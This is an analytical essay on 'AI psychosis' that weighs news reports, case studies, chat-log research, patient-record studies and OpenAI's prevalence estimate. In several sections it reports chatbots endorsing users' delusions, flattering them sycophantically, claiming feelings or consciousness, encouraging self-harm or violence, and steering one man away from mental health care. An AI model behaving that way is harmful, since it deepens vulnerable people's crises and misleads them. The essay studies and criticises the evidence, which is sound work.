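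Missing medical detail is a separate weakness. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), the Harvard psychiatrist John Torous cautioned that media reports may leave out details such as a family history of schizophrenia. Neither June article mentions a family history for anyone. Jutla and colleagues add that a person with no formal diagnosis may still have had an unrecognised or unreported vulnerability, and that potent cannabis can also worsen psychosis. Both warnings apply to the coverage as a whole, but they matter most for the two men in Dupré's second article who were said to have no psychiatric history.

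Dupré admitted to Moe that she had no figures. She told him that she was focusing on measurable effects on people's lives, such as divorces and confused children, and that she had read thousands of pages of transcripts. That is a good basis for describing what chatbots write to people in crisis but a poor one for estimating risk, and she didn't always keep the two separate. In the same interview, for example, she called the release of chatbots a "mass psychological experiment". Her claim about product design, however, doesn't depend on how common the harm is. One transcript in which ChatGPT's replies steer a delusional man away from mental health support is enough reason to ask OpenAI how that happened. Experts interviewed for the Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer similarly agreed in August 2025 that the anecdotes warranted further study.

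### The dispute over the label

James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's College London, told Wired in September 2025 that "AI delusional disorder" would be a more accurate name than "AI psychosis". A King's team that included MacCabe and was led by Hamilton Morrin had found signs of delusions in the reported cases but no hallucinations or disordered thinking, according to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. The criticism applies to the term's general use as much as to Futurism's headline.

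Joseph Pierre, who had defended the word to Futurism in June, also emphasized delusions. He and MacCabe therefore agree on the main symptom but differ on whether delusions alone justify the broader word.

The King's finding is weaker evidence against "psychosis" than it looks. Jutla and colleagues describe the team's paper as an overview of seventeen media reports from May and June 2025. Reporters seldom record whether a person heard voices, so patients may have had hallucinations that the articles don't mention. One of Dupré's cases also seems to involve more than a fixed false belief. The man who tried to speak backwards through time was rambling about mind reading, and afterwards remembered little of the episode. That sounds like disorganised thinking, although only an examination could have established it.

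Jutla and colleagues object mainly to the word "induced". They argue that "AI-induced psychosis" hides the person's underlying vulnerability and gives the software undeserved mystique. They add that some cases concerned mood rather than psychosis, such as that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, though their own article on "AI psychosis" includes him as one of its five cases.

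Dupré had drawn that line more clearly. She told Moe that the Raine case "veers away" from AI psychosis because the boy had talked openly about suicide, treated the chatbot as a friend, and had no visions of saving the world or of sentient AI. She was relying on the family's lawsuit and had not seen the full chats. Her definition was also narrower than her June headline suggests. She described crises of delusion and mania that only "in some cases" become full psychosis.

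Girgis, one of the psychiatrists in Dupré's first June article, co-wrote the criticism by Jutla and colleagues. But he also discussed the subject with the National Academy of Medicine in an interview titled *What is AI Psychosis?*, whose introduction uses the term with a caveat and a definition. People who know the term's faults still use it, usually with a definition.

### A review of the news coverage

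In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026), Chung, Bernier and Hudon examined how journalists present these cases. They searched Google News for articles in English or French about a specific person whose mental health had deteriorated around the time of chatbot use. They screened the first 100 results for each query and kept 71 of 214 articles, which covered 36 cases. Two coders read every article and recorded its tone, evidence and language about cause. They did not try to verify the cases.

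They coded 29 of the 71 headlines as alarmist, meaning the wording emphasised danger, catastrophe or imminent threat. They coded another 8 as moral panic but don't define that category, which makes the figure hard to interpret. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of the 61 articles with usable data, and police or medical records were in only one. Just 4 of the 71 articles noted an alternative explanation.

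The most common causal term was "alleged", used in 33 of 61 articles. Only 5 used "caused", although the authors had expected many journalists to use causal language stronger than their evidence. This counts against Mac Ghlionn's portrayal of a press that declares AI drives people mad. Some of the caution may come from the subject matter, because 42 of the 45 articles coded for legal action mentioned a lawsuit, and reporters routinely write "alleged" about claims in court. But the coders also found that 45 of the 61 articles attributed the harm primarily to the AI system's behaviour. Reporters rarely mentioned other possible causes of the crisis.

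These figures count articles, so a case that ten outlets covered counts ten times as much as a case that only one covered. They also describe coverage of suicide more than of psychosis. Of the 61 articles with a coded outcome, 35 concerned a suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospitalisation. The search allowed articles from November 2022 onwards, but every article in the sample dates from between 16 September 2025 and 19 January 2026. The sample therefore omits Dupré's June investigations and the first reports by Rolling Stone and the New York Times.

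Chung and colleagues repeatedly say that media reports can't establish cause. But when they discuss their results, they write that chatbots "can become catalysts for psychiatric decompensation" in high-risk people, a conclusion their method can't support.

### The June articles by the same measures

The review's categories can still serve as a checklist for Dupré's two investigations.

| Category | Chung and colleagues' sample | Article of 10 June | Article of 28 June |
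|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | Alarmist in 29 of 71 | Alarmist | Alarmist |
| Main evidence | Chat logs or screenshots in 34 of 61 | Relatives and friends, with some screenshots | Relatives and friends, one first-hand account, some chat logs |
| Police or medical records | 1 of 61 | None | None |
| Psychiatric history | Reported or denied in 20 of 71 | Given for two people | Given for all four main cases |
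| Alternative explanation | 4 of 71 | Yes | Only in passing |
| Experts | Quoted in 48 of 71 | Two psychiatrists interviewed | One psychiatrist and one AI researcher interviewed |
| Lawsuit | Mentioned in 42 of 45 | None | None |
| Crisis helpline or similar | 18 of 71 | None | None |

Dupré does best on alternative explanations. In the first article, she considered whether the crisis might have come before the obsession. Almost nobody in the later sample raised that kind of possibility. But she applied the question unevenly to her own cases. One man had a history of depression and substance dependence. According to his ex-wife, he slipped into a "manic" state, stopped eating properly, stayed up all night with the chatbot and left his job to start a hypnotherapy school. Dupré reported his history but didn't discuss whether it might account for the episode.

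The second article is better on psychiatric history and weaker on other causes. Dupré mentioned one man's stressful new job and noted that lack of sleep can worsen psychotic symptoms, but she didn't treat either as an alternative explanation. Another reader might code those mentions as partly addressing other causes.

Dupré found her cases before the wave of litigation against OpenAI, so plaintiffs' lawyers had not selected them or shaped the accounts. But a lawsuit usually has named parties and documents that other reporters can inspect, and her anonymous cases have neither.

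### Two men merged into one

Anonymous cases are also easy to confuse. Jutla and colleagues' second case is "James", a husband and father in New York who works in technology. They cite both Dupré's article of 28 June and Gold's CNN report, and combine details from the two. In their account, James talks to ChatGPT for twelve weeks, comes to believe that he has created a sentient AI and plans a computer to house it. He then loses his job, stops sleeping, attempts suicide and enters a psychiatric hospital.

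James, the man Gold describes, had an experience that lasted nine weeks, during which he spent nearly $1,000 on a computer system for his basement. He was seeking therapy when CNN interviewed him, and Gold mentions no job loss, suicide attempt or hospital stay. His case differs from that of the anonymous husband with the permaculture project in Dupré's article, whose experience lasted twelve weeks and who was admitted to hospital.

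The dates make it very unlikely that James is the man in Dupré's article. That man was in hospital before the article appeared on 28 June. James still believed his chatbot was sentient until he read the Times article about Brooks, which came out on 8 August.

The merger makes James's case much more severe than the one CNN reported. Jutla and colleagues also say that he had no psychiatric history, whereas Gold reports that he took a low-dose antidepressant and had no history of psychosis or delusions.

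Jutla and colleagues also stretch Dupré's evidence when they cite her 28 June article for the claim that chatbots have discouraged people from continuing psychiatric medication. In that article, Copilot went along with a man's own decision to stop. The woman with schizophrenia in Dupré's earlier article is a closer match, but they don't cite that article.

Psychiatrists, including one Dupré had interviewed, helped write the article, which counts towards doctors' continuing education. Someone tallying cases from the article alone would find one man instead of two, and someone who added it to the original reports might count three.

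## What clinicians and researchers found

Researchers who take their cases from the news inherit mistakes like the merging of those two men. Several academic papers on AI psychosis rely on news reports, and others draw on patients, chat logs or hospital records.

### Reviews of news reports

Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues analysed 20 media reports in *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models*, published in The Lancet Psychiatry. The same King's College London group had used 17 news cases in its 2025 preprint, *Delusions by design?*. The group concluded that chatbots might validate or amplify delusional and grandiose ideas, particularly in people already vulnerable to psychosis.

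Girgis had told Dupré much the same, but the review doesn't independently confirm her reporting. If a reporter missed a patient's drug use, or a relative misremembered when a delusion began, the error passes into the review. Such a review is more useful for comparing accounts and suggesting how the harm might happen. Morrin suggests, according to Pharmaceutical Technology, that people used to have delusions about technology and now build delusions together with it.

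News cases can also look like new evidence when they reappear in the medical literature. "Case 13" in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review based on case material, is the set of 36 media-reported cases that Chung and colleagues had gathered from Google News.

Morrin and a colleague had already noticed patients with delusional beliefs that chatbots had validated, according to a Guardian passage in Slashdot's *New Study Raises Concerns About AI Chatbots Fueling Delusional Thinking*.

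### Individual patients

Joseph Pierre, who had reviewed cases for Dupré's second June article, later published one from his own hospital. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional who had worked with language models and understood how they function. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but had never been manic or psychotic. Each day she took 150 mg of venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and 40 mg of methylphenidate, a stimulant.

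After what she called a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she started using GPT-4o, partly to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. She spent another sleepless night pressing ChatGPT to "unlock" information about him. ChatGPT warned that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online, mentioned "digital resurrection tools" and assured her that she was not crazy.

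Within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganised. Her speech was rapid, she jumped from idea to idea, and she believed that ChatGPT was testing her. Clinicians had therefore directly observed symptoms other than delusions, which the King's group had not found in its news reports. Her doctors withheld the methylphenidate, tapered the venlafaxine and tried three antipsychotics in turn. Her delusions resolved on the third, cariprazine, with a sedative as needed for sleep. She went home after seven days.

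Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted the other two drugs. She returned to ChatGPT, named it "Alfred" after Batman's butler, and used it for therapy and long conversations about an evolving relationship, "to see if the boy liked me". Three months after the first episode, when she had slept little because of air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She went back into hospital, responded to cariprazine again and left after three days.

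The cause of the patient's delusions is uncertain because several things changed at once. Before each episode she had lost sleep, was taking a stimulant and was using ChatGPT intensively. Before the second, she had also stopped taking her antipsychotic. By then her ChatGPT account had been switched to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues judged that the second set of delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement. They say this supports the possibility that chatbots are more coincidental than causal, and they allow that the media coverage could be a moral panic.

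They conclude from the logs of the first episode, however, that the chatbot clearly helped her delusions to form. The replies they quote support that, but the idea ChatGPT encouraged seems to have been hers. She had approached the chatbot already wondering whether there was a version of her brother she was "supposed to find".

Pierre and colleagues cite Dupré's 28 June article among the accounts of people who supposedly fell ill with no psychiatric history. Their patient, Ms. A, had no earlier psychosis but became psychotic while using a chatbot heavily, which makes such accounts more credible. Her case also shows the value of a careful history, because she had a mood disorder, a stimulant prescription, severe sleep loss and a lifelong tendency to magical thinking, and a friend or spouse talking to a reporter might not have known about all four.

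Karthik Sarma, one of Pierre's co-authors, told López González about three possible links between heavy chatbot use and psychosis, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. The chatbot use may be a symptom. Sarma has a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, and nobody thinks the showers cause the mania. Chatbot use may also bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or it may make an illness that was coming anyway start sooner or be more severe.

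Other published cases are just as mixed. Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine madness*, report AI psychosis alongside drug-induced psychosis. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians did not consider the chatbot the primary cause, but thought it had influenced the patient's behaviour and engagement with treatment. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who already believed he was receiving coded messages from online media when he entered treatment. He started spending most evenings alone with a chatbot only after that. His chatbot use can't explain why he became ill, though it could have made recovery harder.

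*The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review of patients' chatbot use, goes further than most critics of the news coverage. It says that evidence of this kind can't establish that chatbots cause or even exacerbate psychosis.

### The Stanford chat logs

The Stanford experiment that Dupré cited in June 2025 used simulated patients. Its lead researcher then studied real users. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people.

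Some of the 19 participants volunteered through a survey on whether chatbots might cause unintended harm, which was open from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, the support organisation Dupré had written about, and journalists referred a few whose stories they had investigated. The researchers discarded logs in which they saw no sign of delusions. They thank Etienne Brisson and Allan Brooks for connecting them with participants, so the sample came partly from the same circle of people that reporters had been interviewing.

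The team wrote descriptions of 28 behaviours and had Google's Gemini model check every message against them. On average across participants, the chatbots endorsed a delusion in 29.4% of their messages, while users expressed one in 15.5% of theirs. Chatbots claimed or implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21.2% of their messages. The paper's results section puts sycophancy at more than 70% of chatbot messages, but its introduction puts it at more than 80%.

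These percentages depend on Gemini's labels. The researchers labelled 560 messages themselves and agreed with Gemini on 78%. In 116 of the 124 disagreements, Gemini had flagged a message that most of the human raters would not have, so some of the totals are probably too high. Gemini was much less reliable for some behaviours than for others. In checks of only 20 messages per behaviour, the raters accepted 4 of the 13 messages flagged for attributing grand significance to the user and 9 of the 12 flagged for endorsing delusions.

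Even with that margin of error, the Stanford team went through the full logs and found chatbots repeatedly affirming delusions. This answers one objection to the June articles, that families who share screenshots with a reporter will naturally pick the worst ones. But the logs come from people who had already reported harm, and the study has no comparison group, so chatbots might just as often flatter users who stay well.

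The researchers also tested which messages came before long conversations. For each behaviour, they used a regression to predict the logarithm of the number of messages remaining, controlling for how far through the conversation the message fell. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. This fits Dupré's argument that emotional attachment keeps people using the product, but the researchers note that it could equally mean that people who are already absorbed write more romantic messages.

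The most alarming numbers come from very few people. Participants expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help after 56.4% of them, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10%. For 82 messages about violence towards others, the paper gives two figures for how often chatbots encouraged the violence, a third in one place and 17% in another. Only three participants wrote five or more of the messages about suicide or self-harm, and only two wrote five or more of the violent ones. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

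Dupré covered the study for Futurism in March 2026 and reported the numbers of users and messages. Her headline called it a "Huge Study", but only the number of messages was large.

### What psychiatrists see in their clinics

John Torous, who treats psychosis at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told the Harvard Gazette that he had expected a wave of patients when he started reading about AI psychosis. "But the wave never came," the Gazette wrote. He thinks that chatbots very rarely set off psychosis in someone with no history of it, and that people apply the label whenever AI is involved at all. In a Lancet paper, Torous, Matthew Flathers and Spencer Roux proposed asking which of four roles the chatbot played.

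| Role | What it means | Torous's example |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | The chatbot triggers psychosis in someone with no history of it | A person who was unlikely to become ill starts using a chatbot and develops symptoms |
| Amplifier | The chatbot worsens an existing illness | A patient who was managing well stays up all night in a fake romance with a chatbot, sleeps less and withdraws from people |
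| Co-author | The chatbot encourages risky action through a story that develops over time | A British teenager broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the queen, after a chatbot affirmed his claim to be an assassin |
| Object | The chatbot becomes what the delusion is about | A person developing schizophrenia decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers, and would probably become ill without it |

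Only the Windsor Castle case is real. The roles help sort out the news reports' claims, but one person's case can fit several of them. The husband in Dupré's second article believed he had created a sentient AI, which makes the chatbot the object of his delusion. If his wife was right that he had no psychiatric history, the chatbot might also have been the catalyst.

Other clinicians have seen more than Torous. According to *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* in Becker's Behavioral Health, more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described mostly negative experiences to the New York Times. A forensic psychiatrist in Sacramento said chatbots had intensified delusions in two of about 30 people she evaluated over violent felony charges in one year. A psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center had seen seven patients whose delusions escalated after sustained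 conversations with AI.

These accounts don't necessarily contradict Torous's. A hundred clinicians is a small share of the profession, and they could all be right even if most of their colleagues see no such cases. Torous also said that patients are not arriving at hospital blaming AI, but people who believe what a chatbot has told them have little reason to blame it. Unless staff ask about chatbot use, a lack of reports is weak evidence that the problem is rare.

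### Patient records

Søren Dinesen Østergaard predicted in 2023 that chatbots could fuel delusions. To look for such cases, his team later searched the notes of 53,974 patients of the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two assessors read the notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. The main problem was delusions for 11 of them, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six, and an eating disorder for five. Another 32 patients seemed to be using chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

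This is the best independent support for the early news stories because of its timing. The search covered notes up to 12 June 2025, two days after Dupré's first investigation appeared, so her coverage is very unlikely to have prompted Danish doctors to write the notes. Rolling Stone's article had been out for only five weeks by then.

The 38 patients are about 0.07% of those whose notes the team searched, but this figure can't be used as a rate of harm because staff had not routinely asked about chatbots. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard called the cases "the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but the study can't show how many cases the notes missed. The researchers also stress that they found no direct proof that chatbots caused the harm, since nobody knows how the patients would have fared without one.

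Futurism overstated the study by Østergaard's team when it reported, as a finding, that the risks of chatbot use may be "severe or even fatal" for some patients. The team used that phrase in the introduction to summarise concerns from earlier work, much of it based on news and online accounts.

An American preprint from June 2026, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, used similar methods at Vanderbilt. The researchers searched records from December 2022 to April 2026 for AI keywords and kept the 73 patients whose primary diagnosis included psychosis. Three raters decided that 28 had AI psychosis and 17 had used AI without apparent effect. The other 28 had delusions about AI but no documented conversations with it. Counting this last group as cases would have doubled the total. Some of the seven patients described by the Vanderbilt psychologist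 may be among the 28 with AI psychosis, so adding the two figures could count some people twice.

The abstract calls AI psychosis "infrequent" but does not give the number of patients whose records were searched, so readers can't calculate a rate from it. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, similarly reports a "small fraction" of patients.

Seventeen of the 28 (61%) were in a first psychotic episode, a significantly larger share than in the other two groups. This supports Dupré's attention to people with no earlier psychosis. It doesn't show that chatbots made them ill, because someone in a first episode may have been developing the illness for months. Doctors may also ask new patients more questions about daily life and so record more chatbot use.

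Using Torous's four roles, the raters classed 18 of the 28 patients as amplifier cases. At least seven of those 18 must therefore have been in a first episode. Torous reserves the amplifier role for people with a documented history of psychosis or delusions, so the Vanderbilt team seems to have applied it more broadly, to symptoms that had begun before the chatbot made them worse.

Most of the 28 cases date from after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers point to that model's greater sycophancy. The timing is weak evidence for this explanation because more than half of the search period falls after the release, and the number of people using ChatGPT was growing throughout.

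Sarma and Pierre plan a study with Stanford that would compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records, which neither record study did. The comparison could show whether symptoms or heavy chatbot use came first.

### OpenAI's estimate

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* how often ChatGPT's users show signs of psychosis or mania. It put the share at about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. The Decoder multiplied the first figure by roughly 800 million weekly users and got 560,000 people.

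OpenAI's figure of 7 users in 10,000 counts signs of psychosis or mania in text, not diagnoses. It isn't a count of AI psychosis, because it includes mania and people who were ill before they used ChatGPT or became ill for unrelated reasons. OpenAI warns that its detection system has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. If the system wrongly flagged 5 healthy users in every 10,000, most of the total would be false alarms. It would also miss anyone whose delusions didn't show in what they typed.

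The estimate supplies a denominator, which the news reports lacked, and shows that a very large number of people may be talking to ChatGPT while psychotic or manic. How ChatGPT responds to them therefore matters even if it never makes a healthy person ill. OpenAI's automated tests rated 27% of replies from the August 2025 version of GPT-5 as acceptable on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult mental health conversations, compared with 92% for the updated model. Dupré had argued that OpenAI could fix the problem, and an improvement of that size within about two months suggests that much of the behaviour was under the company's control.

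### Professional bodies and the October 2026 paper

Professional organisations have taken up the subject without waiting for proof of cause. In an episode of its *Psych News Special Report*, the American Psychiatric Association teaches clinicians to look for warning signs in thought, mood, behaviour and sleep, and to pause a patient's harmful exposure to AI. The episode's title uses "AI-Induced Psychosis", a term Jutla and colleagues had criticised. The American Psychological Association's *Understanding "AI psychosis"* (2026), a September article in its magazine, keeps the popular name in quotation marks but refers to "AI-induced psychological harm" in its summary. According to the article, psychologists are pushing for safeguards for vulnerable users. Asking patients about chatbots is sound advice whatever the cause turns out to be, but the word "induced" goes beyond what the patient studies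 have established.

Dupré's own headlines have the same weakness. In October 2026 she reported on a paper in JMIR Mental Health by researchers at Northeastern University London and King's College London. They linked emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment, worsening symptoms, harmful advice and self-harm, but also noted possible benefits such as short-term relief from loneliness. The headline was "The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions Appear to Be Causing Serious Psychological Harms, New Research Finds" (Dupré, 2026). In the article, she more carefully writes "linked to" and explains that the paper draws on existing research, so any uncertainty about cause in the earlier studies remains in the new one.
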